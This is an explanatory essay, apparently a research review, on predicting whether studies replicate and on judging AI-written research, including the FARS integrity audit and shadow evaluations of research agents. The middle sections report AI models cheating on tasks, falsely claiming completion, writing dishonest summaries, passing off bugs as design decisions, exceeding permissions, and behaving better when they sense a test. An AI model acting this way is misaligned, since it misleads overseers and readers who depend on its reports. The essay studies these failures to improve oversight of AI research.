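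A separate team ran a market on the same claims and set each opening price from the original p-value. Those opening prices were right 76% of the time, and the final prices 69%. The difference is only two claims, so trading may not have made the forecasts worse, but it showed no sign of improving on the p-value.

### How to score a probability

The Brier score takes a forecaster's confidence into account, whereas the percentage of correct predictions counts a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a successful replication and 0 for a failure, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the study replicates and 0.64 if it fails. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

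The score has three parts. To calculate them, put all the claims with the same forecast into one group:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and the share of its claims that replicated. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's replication rate and the overall rate, so it measures how well the forecaster separates claims that replicate from those that don't. Uncertainty is the overall replication rate multiplied by the failure rate. It depends only on the claims and is highest, at 0.25, when half of them replicate.

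Suppose a forecaster gives 50 claims an 80% chance of replicating, and 40 of them do, then gives another 50 a 20% chance, and 10 of them do. The forecasts match the replication rates, so the calibration error is zero. Each group's rate is 0.3 away from the overall rate of 0.5, so the resolution is 0.3² = 0.09, and the score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. The Center for Open Science considers automated forecasts a viable way to evaluate research only if they consistently score below 0.20. A well-calibrated forecaster could just about reach 0.20 by sorting claims into two equal groups with 72% and 28% chances.

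Overconfidence can outweigh the benefit of real knowledge. If a forecaster says 90% and 10% when the true rates are 60% and 40%, the resolution is 0.01 but the calibration error is 0.09. The resulting Brier score is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone who knows nothing would get by always saying 50%.

By this measure, people have also struggled to reach the target. Chandrashekar and colleagues' markets scored 0.22 and their survey 0.24, while giving every study a 57% chance of replicating, the average rate, would have scored 0.245. The p-value rule would have scored about 0.20 in Gordon and colleagues' data, assuming that roughly half the findings fell on each side of the cutoff. That figure is optimistic because it comes from testing the rule on the same studies that supplied its percentages.

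### Early hopes for machine forecasts

The first automated forecasts seemed very accurate. A talk at the Metascience 2019 conference described a model trained on 96 studies that was as accurate as prediction markets and had an AUC of up to 0.78 on new studies. *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues, 2022) describes a market in which all the traders were bots. Each bot bought contracts on papers whose features, such as p-values and citation counts, fell within its own region of the data. After each round of training, the program deleted the bots that had lost money and made altered copies of the profitable ones.

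The bots were right 89% of the time, but they traded on only 68 of the 192 papers because the others were too unlike their training data. Tossing a coin for the remaining 124 would lower the overall accuracy to about 64%. Another model was trained on the text of 388 replicated studies and used to estimate the replicability of more than 14,000 psychology papers. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (Mottelson and Kontogiorgos, 2023) found duplicate papers in the training data, which can inflate a model's measured performance if one copy ends up in the test set. The model's predictions also correlated with language style, which has no causal effect on whether a finding replicates.

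*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes the three machine systems that could not reliably predict replication in SCORE. One was a later bot market, and the others used methods such as mapping the structure of a paper's argument. The teams had few replication outcomes, so they designed the systems to predict what human experts would say. This limits how well the systems can predict replication. If expert forecasts correlate at 0.5 with the outcomes, and the machine's forecasts correlate at 0.5 with the experts', the machine's forecasts will correlate at only 0.25 with the outcomes unless they happen to reproduce the part of the experts' forecasts that was right.

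Letting people trade alongside bots may improve replication forecasts. Chakravorti and colleagues trained bots on 402 replication outcomes, then tested markets of people and bots on 30 unpublished outcomes from SCORE. These mixed markets did at least as well as bots alone in most fields, but not in marketing or education. Bots alone were easy to beat, though. According to a review on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, the bots alone predicted success for all 30 claims, at prices between about 0.62 and 0.76.

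### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) is a better guide to what newer machine systems can do than SCORE, which ended in 2022. Teams in this open competition could use any automated method, including language models and agents. They received hundreds of past replication outcomes to learn from, then a list of new claims with information such as the effect size and p-value. Without seeing the replication results, they submitted a probability that each claim would replicate.

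| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Source of claims | Replication rate | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap between highest- and lowest-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | SCORE | 52% | 0 | 4 points |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | SCORE | 55% | 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | Health behaviour project | 46% | 8 | 32 points |

The last column shows how much more often claims with the highest forecasts replicated than claims with the lowest. The table uses each team's best set of forecasts, chosen after the results were known, so it slightly overstates how accurate the teams were.

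In the first round, every team scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports a median AUC of 0.53, barely better than random. The teams had p-values for many of the claims, so either p-values predicted replication less well in this sample than in the older projects or the teams used them badly.

In the second round, the median AUC rose to 0.66 and the median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. Of the claims in the top fifth, 78% replicated, compared with 33% in the bottom fifth. Being in the top fifth had a likelihood ratio of about three, meaning it roughly tripled the odds that a claim would replicate. That is useful for deciding what to check first, but someone who accepted every claim in the top fifth would still be wrong about more than one in five.

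Before this round, the organisers had released the first round's outcomes, which came from the same project as the new claims. All eight returning teams did worse than the constant forecast in the first round and better than it in this one. Better methods may explain some of the improvement, but the teams could also now learn from the released outcomes how replications in SCORE tended to turn out.

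The third round used 46 claims from a different replication project, on health behaviour, and replicators had finished 41 of them by the time of scoring. The forecasts still ranked claims fairly well, with 61% of the top fifth replicating and 29% of the bottom fifth. But they were less well calibrated, and claims with the highest forecasts replicated much less often than predicted. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams had become used to the higher replication rates of the earlier rounds. That can't explain the whole decline, because overestimating every probability by nine points adds only about 0.008 to a Brier score. With 41 claims, some of it may be bad luck. The organisers promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

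Language models are doing well at related tasks. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, a competition to forecast the results of randomised trials, cites evidence that language models predict the effects of survey experiments at least as well as people do. Entrants work from the plan of a trial, so a well-written paper cannot sway their forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on general questions. But *The copier line* relays the objections that the human forecasts were two years old and that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices in its input. A new alignment paper has no such market price.

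### What a forecaster for alignment papers would need

Nobody could run a competition like this for alignment research today, because there seems to be no collection of alignment papers with known replication outcomes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that independent replications are uncommon across AI and that researchers have little incentive to try to break published results. Existing datasets cover other fields. For example, the 432 outcomes that Chakravorti and colleagues have made public come from the social and behavioural sciences.

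*MLReplicate* (2026) is closer in subject, covering papers from several areas of machine learning, including generative models and fairness. However, it tests how well automated research systems can repeat a paper's work, not whether the paper's claims are true. The same applies to Replica, a large set of replication tasks that *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) uses to train an agent. An agent may fail to replicate a paper because the original claim is false, because the paper leaves out a necessary detail, or because the agent made a mistake.

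These mistakes would put wrong labels in the training data. Suppose half of a set of papers are sound, and an agent replicates 70% of the sound ones and 10% of the rest. Then a quarter of the papers it fails to replicate are sound, and a forecaster trained on the agent's results would learn to underestimate the chance that similar papers are sound. Agents could still do most of the replication work if people investigated the failures before recording them.

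A usable dataset would therefore have to start with new replications. The organisers would choose papers at random, because papers that somebody already doubted would give the wrong base rate. For each paper, they would pick one claim and decide in advance what counts as success, including which new models and datasets the replicators should try. They would also keep some outcomes secret to test the forecasts. If a forecaster is right 70% of the time, the standard error of their measured accuracy is about seven percentage points with 40 secret outcomes, and still about four with 130.

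Groups of alignment researchers could start forecasting with the repliCATS procedure now, since people don't need hundreds of training examples. But without replication outcomes, nobody would know how accurate their forecasts were, and the COVID-19 study is a reason not to assume that experience makes them good at it. The dataset should include some papers produced by AI agents, because the Challenge teams' probabilities became less reliable on claims from a different project, and a change from human to AI authors could easily matter more.

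## Why AI-written research can look sound when it is not

Most of the evidence about which features and forecasts predict replication comes from papers that people wrote. When AI agents write the papers, a feature can look the same but no longer help the reader judge whether a result will replicate.

### How a marker stops being informative

A careful ablation table is useful evidence that a paper is sound if, as in the earlier example, 80% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones have one. If half the papers on a topic are sound, seeing the table raises the probability that a paper is sound from 50% to 80%. If agents then write all the papers and include the table in every one, the likelihood ratio falls from 4:1 to 1:1, and the reader's estimate should stay at 50%.

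The change can also be gradual. If agents write half the papers and the reader can't tell which, 90% of sound papers and 60% of unsound ones have the marker. The ratio is 1.5, so seeing the marker raises the probability that a paper is sound only to 60%. A missing marker still lowers that probability to 20%, because only human authors leave the marker out, but fewer papers lack it.

A reader who doesn't notice the change would do better to ignore the markers. Saying 80% when the true probability is 50% gives an average Brier score of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50% (lower is better). A reader who sees three such markers and treats them as independent will multiply three ratios of 4 to 1 to get 64 to 1, become 98% confident, and score about 0.48.

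### Which markers are cheap to produce

A feature of a paper helps readers tell sound research from unsound only if it is harder to produce when the research is unsound. An AI system that writes competently can produce hedged wording, formal notation and a long list of references whether or not the research is sound. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's report on a test in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 for biology and other technical problems. The model cited literature "with only shallow contextual relevance" and overestimated how new its ideas were. A reference list from such a model is poor evidence that earlier work supports its claims.

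Ablation tables take significant computing time, but the same amount whether or not the main claim is true. If test questions have leaked into the training data, for example, every row will be equally contaminated and the table will still look tidy.

Even candour about failures can be weak evidence of careful research. Tang and colleagues designed FARS, their automated research system, to write up negative results instead of dropping them. Reviewers praised a detailed analysis of errors or failures in 18% of their reviews, which Tang and colleagues attribute to that design choice. A human author who discusses at length what went wrong is probably being careful, but FARS does this by default in every project.

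It is much harder for unsound research to succeed on unseen data than to be well written. Suppose a method that works passes a held-out test 80% of the time, and one that doesn't work passes 5% of the time by luck. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises the probability that the method works from 50% to 94%, and better writing changes neither pass rate. But this is true only if somebody else runs the test, because "we evaluated the method on held-out data" is easy to write whether or not it is true.

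### What reviewers found in the FARS papers

FARS had several safeguards against unsound papers. At the ideas stage, one agent searched the literature and drafted proposals, another criticized weak ideas, and a third accepted proposals or sent them back. If the drafts kept failing, the system went ahead with the best one. Because agents tend to attempt a whole study at once and declare it finished after shallow work, Tang and colleagues had a separate program assign the experiments one at a time. A second agent had to approve the plan for each experiment. At the writing stage, the system checked the citations, compared the numbers with the saved results and looked for overstated claims.

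All 88 human reviewers selected had reviewed papers before, and 72 had reviewed more than 20, though most were still PhD students. They picked papers in their own areas, and each paper had at most three reviewers. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had access to its code, logs and raw output. The review form followed that of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with ratings of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 and a threshold of 6 for acceptance. Reviewers were instructed not to mark papers down for being short, and to treat a well-tested negative result as a real contribution.

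The average rating across 282 reviews was 3.17. About half the ratings were 0 or 2, 31% were 4, 18% were 6, and none were 8 or 10. Sixteen of the 140 reviewed papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Because no rating was above 6, a paper with several reviewers could average 6 only if they all gave it a 6. This happened for just two of the 95 papers with several reviewers, and it would have happened for one or two if those reviewers had assigned their 6s at random. One favourable review is therefore weak evidence that a second reviewer would agree.

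The reviews also show roughly how informative different strengths are when one system writes all the papers. The table compares how often reviewers praised each strength in reviews with a score of 0 or 2 and in reviews with a score of 6.

| Strength praised | Reviews rating 0 or 2 | Reviews rating 6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and contribution | 21.5% | 54.0% | 2.5 |
| Results | 38.9% | 64.0% | 1.6 |
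| Experiments and evaluation | 52.8% | 78.0% | 1.5 |
| Methodology and soundness | 59.7% | 74.0% | 1.2 |
| Motivation | 52.1% | 64.0% | 1.2 |
| Writing and presentation | 40.3% | 36.0% | 0.9 |

Reviewers praised the writing about as often in unfavourable reviews as in favourable ones, but complained about it half as often in the favourable ones. Presentation scores correlated with the overall rating at 0.45, compared with 0.65 for soundness and 0.74 for contribution. All these links are probably weaker than they look, because the same person wrote the comments and chose the scores, and a reviewer who likes a paper will find more to praise. A high rating also doesn't mean a paper is correct. Reviewers criticised the experiments in 93% of all reviews and in every review that gave a 6, most often because the paper tested its claim on too few datasets or in too narrow a setting.

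### The integrity audit

Tang and colleagues asked their reviewers not to assume good faith, and to check each paper against its code, logs and data for eight kinds of problem. Reviewers were told to record a violation only if something was deceptive or the project's own files contradicted a claim. They recorded violations in 47 of the 282 reviews, affecting 39 of the 140 papers (28%). A language model then classified 124 reviews (44%) as describing at least one of the eight problems in their written comments, though many of these reviews treated the problem as an ordinary weakness.

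| Problem | Reviews describing it | Of these, reviews that recorded a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Biased experimental design, such as unequal comparisons or hidden bad runs | 64 | 22 |
| Contradictory statements or numbers within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Vague, templated or overconfident writing | 31 | 4 |
| Methods or baselines that don't exist or differ from the code | 22 | 20 |
| Results that the logs contradict or that nobody can trace | 21 | 16 |
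| Citations that don't exist or don't support the claim | 16 | 13 |
| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 | 3 |
| False claims of novelty | 5 | 1 |

The system's own checks at the writing stage should have removed invented citations and untraceable numbers. Some got through anyway, and a reader with only the finished paper would have had little chance of noticing that the method it described differed from the code.

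Of the 22 reviews that mention a false method, 20 also record a violation. This shows that reviewers usually took the problem seriously once they noticed it, but nobody knows how many false methods they missed. The data therefore don't support Tang and colleagues' conclusion that reviewers reliably caught the most serious problems.

The small overlap between reviewers suggests that they missed many violations. The 47 reviews with violations covered 39 papers, so at most eight papers had a violation from more than one reviewer, even though 95 papers had two or three reviewers. A simple model assumes that every reviewer has the same chance of spotting a violation, independently of the others, and never raises a false alarm. Under this model, the totals fit if each reviewer spots about 27% of violations and about 60% of the papers contain one. This rough estimate is very uncertain, since a few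 more or fewer overlaps would change it a lot. Some of the mismatch is probably disagreement about what counts as a violation, but reliable detection should still have produced much more overlap.

Reviewers reported violations in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a rating of 0, but in only 2% of those that gave a 6. This does not show that highly rated papers are honest, because a reviewer who finds invented results will naturally lower the rating, and one who never opens the logs may give a high rating and report no violation. One of the three papers that Tang and colleagues chose as representative got ratings of 6, 6 and 4, although one of its reviewers raised concerns about integrity after looking at the project's files.

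Tang and colleagues ran the same language-model reviewer on papers from FARS and six earlier systems. It gave the FARS papers an average score of 5.00, the highest of any system, whereas the human average per paper was 3.23. The researchers use the automated scores to rank systems, not to estimate how many papers deserve acceptance.

### Why better agents may leave errors that are harder to find

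These problems may become rarer as agents improve, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the remaining ones will be harder to find. They give several reasons why reviewers would miss errors more often in a single piece of AI research than in human work.

One reason is that developers train agents on human approval, which removes the mistakes that human judges notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors, and reviewers would catch 80 of them. If training removes 72 of those 80, only 28 errors remain, but reviewers would catch 8 of them. The share of errors they catch has fallen from 80% to 29%.

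In this example, reviewers still miss 20 errors, so that alone doesn't show that the papers have become more dangerous. They could become more dangerous if training adds new hidden errors, since hiding a flaw can earn the same approval as fixing it, or if reviewers check less once they rarely see a mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues support their concern with figures from system cards, the reports that developers publish on their models' tests. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed a task in 29% of samples. Both models came out in the first half of 2026, and newer ones have done much better on tests of similar behaviour:

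- OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it had permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.
- According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.
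- Anthropic asked models to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. Digital Applied (2026), a web agency's blog, gives the results from Anthropic's June system card. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, Fable 5 4.6% and Mythos 5 6.0%.

These percentages come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend, but they suggest that the figures of 45% and 29% no longer describe current models. They still fit the argument about training. Digital Applied notes that Mythos 5 was more likely to present a real bug as a design decision than to report it. A reader can refute a false claim that all the tests passed by running them, but has to know what the code was supposed to do to recognize a bug presented as a design decision.

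In a similar example from November 2026, peralice ran several models on tasks that gave them an opportunity to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, and Opus 5.5 had the next lowest rate, at about 30%. At first, the automated grader seemed to have marked runs as cheating by mistake, because the model's account of its solution was so reasonable. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in that account differed slightly from those in the code, and that the difference changed what the solution did. This was only a couple of days' work, but peralice nearly missed the cheating even while looking for it.

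Low rates of cheating in tests may also overstate how honest a model is elsewhere. When peralice added a line saying that one task was part of a benchmark, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, often seems to notice when it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, a judge model concluded that this awareness had influenced Mythos 5.2's choices. The system card gives little indication of how much it changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI likewise cautions that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

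### Unfamiliar mistakes, volume and arguments nobody can follow

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that agents may make mistakes no human would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can read the name. A reviewer might think to check file names, but models can also recognise a text's author from subtle clues, and few people would check for that.

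An agent can misread an instruction that seems obvious. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told Astra that the aim was to evaluate its own ability at chess, and left a chess engine available. Astra used the engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer, so somebody reading only that answer would have credited Astra with the engine's play. When Hoang defined "own ability" as the model's own reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five games. Hoang suggests that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. If so, some of what researchers record as cheating is misunderstanding that clearer instructions would fix.

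FARS provides only limited evidence about unfamiliar mistakes. Most of the problems its reviewers described, such as unequal comparisons and contradictory numbers, also occur in human-written papers. But reviewers could only describe the mistakes they noticed, so they may have missed unfamiliar ones.

Agents that write more papers will make more errors in total, and hurried reviewers will catch fewer of them. FARS produced papers faster than its reviewers could read them, which supports the first claim. Hurry may matter less than it seems, because the 55 active reviewers wrote only about five reviews each over three weeks, and the small overlap in the violations they recorded suggests that they missed many even at that pace.

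Some alignment research may depend on concepts that people can't follow at all, though this is the argument with the least evidence so far. Bowkis and colleagues are thinking mainly of research on superintelligent systems, and a person with the code could understand all the problems in the FARS papers. In a November evaluation, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

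Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors to multiply when agents choose the measures of success as well as trying to score well on them, because any later work that uses a flawed measure inherits the flaw. Current agents are already weak at choosing measures. In June, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task and saw it make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A reviewer who checks only whether the reported score is accurate would miss such errors.

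### Can readers simply trust AI research less?

"Slop" is a common name for AI output that looks good but isn't. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* quotes the alignment researcher John Wentworth on how slop could lead to disaster. In his scenario, a laboratory builds an AI system that can speed up research, and its alignment team asks the system how to align a superintelligence. The answer "looks fine at first glance", and the team cannot test it by building a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. They go ahead with the plan, and it does not work.

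One reader of Bowkis and colleagues' paper replied online that people would not be easily fooled, because they would notice some slop, realise there must be more, and give less weight to everything agents produce. A developer might learn only as much from millions of AI-written papers as from a few thousand human ones. On this view, poor research mostly wastes time and changes people's opinions little.

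The marker calculation supports this reply up to a point. A reader who knows that agents put ablation tables in every paper keeps their estimate at 50%, which is right on average. But reviewing can still waste a lot of time. The 95 FARS papers with more than one reviewer took 237 reviews, and only two of those papers were approved by every reviewer, which works out to nearly 120 reviews per unanimously approved paper.

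Readers need to know roughly how unreliable the research is. Reviewers can find out by thoroughly checking a random sample of papers, and they have to repeat this for each new model because error rates can change quickly. Someone used to Sonnet 4.6's summaries would distrust Fable 5 far too much. Trusting a model too much is more dangerous, and peralice's first impression of Fable 5.2 shows how easily a run of honest-looking work can lead to it. Small amounts of misplaced trust also add up. Someone who started at even odds and treated the papers' errors as independent would reach odds of more than 100 to 1 after 50 papers with a likelihood ratio of just 1.1 each.

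Trusting the research less also doesn't correct errors that mostly point the same way. Suppose a model deceives users in 10% of cases, but the agents' tests tend to miss deception and report 4%. A reader who expected 20% and gives the report little weight will end up closer to 20% than to 4%, which is reasonably safe. A reader who expected 5% will end up between 4% and 5%, however little weight they give the report, and will still underestimate the deception.

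Research that everyone discounts will delay deployment if the developer requires convincing evidence that a model is safe before deploying it. But if the developer deploys unless someone produces convincing evidence of danger, the same research won't prevent deployment, even though it has misled nobody.

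## Expert review of finished papers

Readers who can't judge a paper by its appearance often rely on experts who have read it. Machine-learning conferences organise expert review on a large scale. Each submission goes to several reviewers, who usually don't know who wrote it, and a senior researcher called an area chair weighs their reviews. The decision is good evidence about a paper only if another set of competent reviewers would probably have reached the same decision.

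### Two committees, one set of papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has tested this twice. In 2014, its programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, an experiment they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They split the reviewers at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees covered the same areas of expertise. Authors replied to each committee separately, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee accepted it.

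The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that ended up with two decisions (25.9%). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report a rate of 23.0% for a repeat of the experiment in 2021. The committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. With an acceptance rate of 22.7%, two committees deciding at random would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35% of the papers. The real committees disagreed only about a third less often.

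If the disagreements split evenly, each committee accepted 11.5% of the papers against the other's judgement, about half of everything it accepted. So a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, and a paper that one rejected had a 15% chance. The committees agreed even less about which papers deserved special presentations. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

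In a simple model where 22.7% of submissions are good and the committees judge each paper independently, a committee would have to accept about 68% of the good papers and 9% of the others to match the 2021 results. An acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of about 7 and raises the probability that a paper is good from 23% to 68%.

That is less informative than it sounds, because "good" in this model only means that committees tend to like the paper. A mistake that most reviewers overlook does not show up as disagreement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. It adds that the growth in submissions has left many papers with reviewers who are inexperienced or work in other areas.

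### The first AI-written papers to pass

Developers of automated research systems have still used peer review as a test. In 2025, Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to an ICLR workshop with the organisers' consent. Nobody edited the papers, but people picked the most promising outputs at each stage. They chose the final three by checking that the idea suited the workshop, the code ran and implemented the idea, and the formatting was correct. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

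One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The team withdrew it, as planned, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. The other two did not reach the threshold. Researchers on the team also reviewed all three papers and concluded that one was good enough for a workshop and none was good enough for the main conference.

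This was the first time a fully AI-generated paper had passed such a review, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Three average submissions would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. The acceptance is also weak evidence that the paper was sound. If half the submissions were sound, then even if the workshop accepted all of those, it must have accepted 40% of the unsound ones to reach 70%. A sound paper would then have been at most 2.5 times as likely to be accepted as an unsound one.

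Later in 2025, the company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at a more selective venue, the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. The paper was about automatically getting language models to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. According to Kirgis and colleagues, people helped with the manuscript, the internal review and the reply to reviewers. Their survey of such projects reports that three papers were submitted for The AI Scientist, but gives no number for Zochi.

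A reader needs to know how many papers the system wrote, how many the developer submitted, and how people chose between them, because a developer who submits enough weak papers can get one accepted by chance. Suppose a system writes only papers that a typical committee would reject, and each has a 15% chance of acceptance, as such papers did at NeurIPS in 2021. If the developer submits 20 of them, the chance of at least one acceptance is 96%. At FARS's cost of roughly $1,120 per paper, 20 papers would cost about $22,000. The developer could then truthfully announce an acceptance without mentioning the rejections, much like a researcher who runs 20 statistical tests and reports only the one that worked.

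Both systems used models that are now well out of date. A newer system, described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, wrote five papers, which two AI reviewers assessed. One reviewer judged all five to be at workshop level, while the other gave a clear yes for that level in only three of its ten reviews. Neither gave any paper a clear yes for a main conference.

### Asking the people who know the question best

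Kirgis and colleagues tried to avoid the problems of blind review with what they call shadow evaluations. They give an agent the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the result, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas of language models, stable patterns of behaviour that can affect, for instance, how likely a model is to cheat in training. The agent had to find out whether one can break a persona into separate traits, then measure and control them by changing the model's weights. The other, by a team including Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions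 from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off only when new data have changed in a way that hurts the model's accuracy.

The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, further credit for GPUs, and web access. The six days included a 24-hour extension, which the organisers granted after both agents handed in papers that their own AI reviewer rated "Weak Reject". The organisers also fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable rewrite.

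The original authors rejected both papers clearly:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The reviewers gave specific reasons. In the personas paper, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa, the paper's reviewer, called this potentially circular because the training text could raise the count without changing much else. In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this "proof by example". He also noted that the alarm the agent recommended instead was very close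 to published methods and did much worse on real changes in the data (an AUC of 0.60) than on artificial ones (0.76).

Before the experiment, twelve of the study's coauthors had given a median probability of 30% that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. They were too pessimistic about the engineering, though. Nine of the eleven who answered expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents debugged their rented GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a single script to reproduce all the results. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the initial hypotheses resembled their own. Africa also considered it significant that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misaligned more broadly.

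### Where the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what makes research publishable. They dropped ambitious hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, and presented weak negative results as real findings.
- They responded to criticism without much imagination. When a review attacked the design of an experiment, they usually narrowed the claim or added a caveat instead of designing a better one.
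- They did not start again when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and never fundamentally changed direction in the more than 100 hours it had left.
- They used their resources badly. Both spent less than half of the $3,000, and one declared its project finished seven hours early, just after another rejection from its own reviewer.
- They lost track of instructions. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers also broke the page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

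The agents had to hand in a paper and could not simply report that they had failed, which may have helped push the TabPFN agent towards claiming a negative result.

The team then repeated the TabPFN experiment with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent found a dataset with real changes in it, a clear improvement. But it spent the entire $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly. Its paper made no new contribution either.

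Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, which they define as hiding or misrepresenting experiments to make a conclusion more compelling. Seven of the eleven coauthors had expected selective reporting. Instead, the agents started with more appealing claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. Subagents, the copies to which the main agent delegated tasks, invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. This is encouraging, but there were very few runs, and the agent had been explicitly told to double-check its subagents' work. Some coauthors also thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking.

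### Objections to shadow evaluation

Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that could write an acceptable paper for half of all such questions would still fail on both a quarter of the time, and one with a 78% success rate would fail on both about 5% of the time. Neither paper was close to acceptance, which makes a high success rate less plausible, but the low scores don't show how agents would do on other types of question. Kirgis and colleagues chose questions that demanded creativity, and they acknowledge that agents may do better on incremental research.

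The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Africa showed some sign of this preference when he wrote, in a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An answer can be good without making the same point as the original. However, the main criticisms don't depend on the reviewers' taste. Anyone can check that the personas paper had no figures apart from one diagram, or see that a few failed signals don't rule out all others. AI reviewers that saw only the finished papers made many of the same criticisms.

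In the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's leaders say that the well-known position they already held in the debate over whether AI will soon automate its own development could have influenced the study. One core team member was also an author of the original TabPFN paper, which is another possible source of bias. The team recruited coauthors with other views and released the reviews, and it wants "adversarial collaborators", people who expect a different result, to join in future. It could also ask the reviewers to grade a mixture of human and AI papers on the same question without telling them which are which. That would show how much knowing that an AI wrote a paper lowers its scores, but it would be hard to find a second human team that had worked on the same unpublished question.

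Shadow evaluation is also impractical for checking each new paper, because it only works if people have already done the research. It is better suited to estimating how often a particular agent's work is good. A developer could use that estimate as the starting odds that the agent's next paper is good, if it addresses a similar kind of question.

### Newer models and a checklist from scientists

Kirgis and colleagues planned further runs on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but do not seem to have published any by early December. The closest test is in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which included even newer models. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 as yet unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. They also listed the conditions that a successful paper on each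 follow-up would have to meet. The agents saw these conditions in advance and had no time limit.

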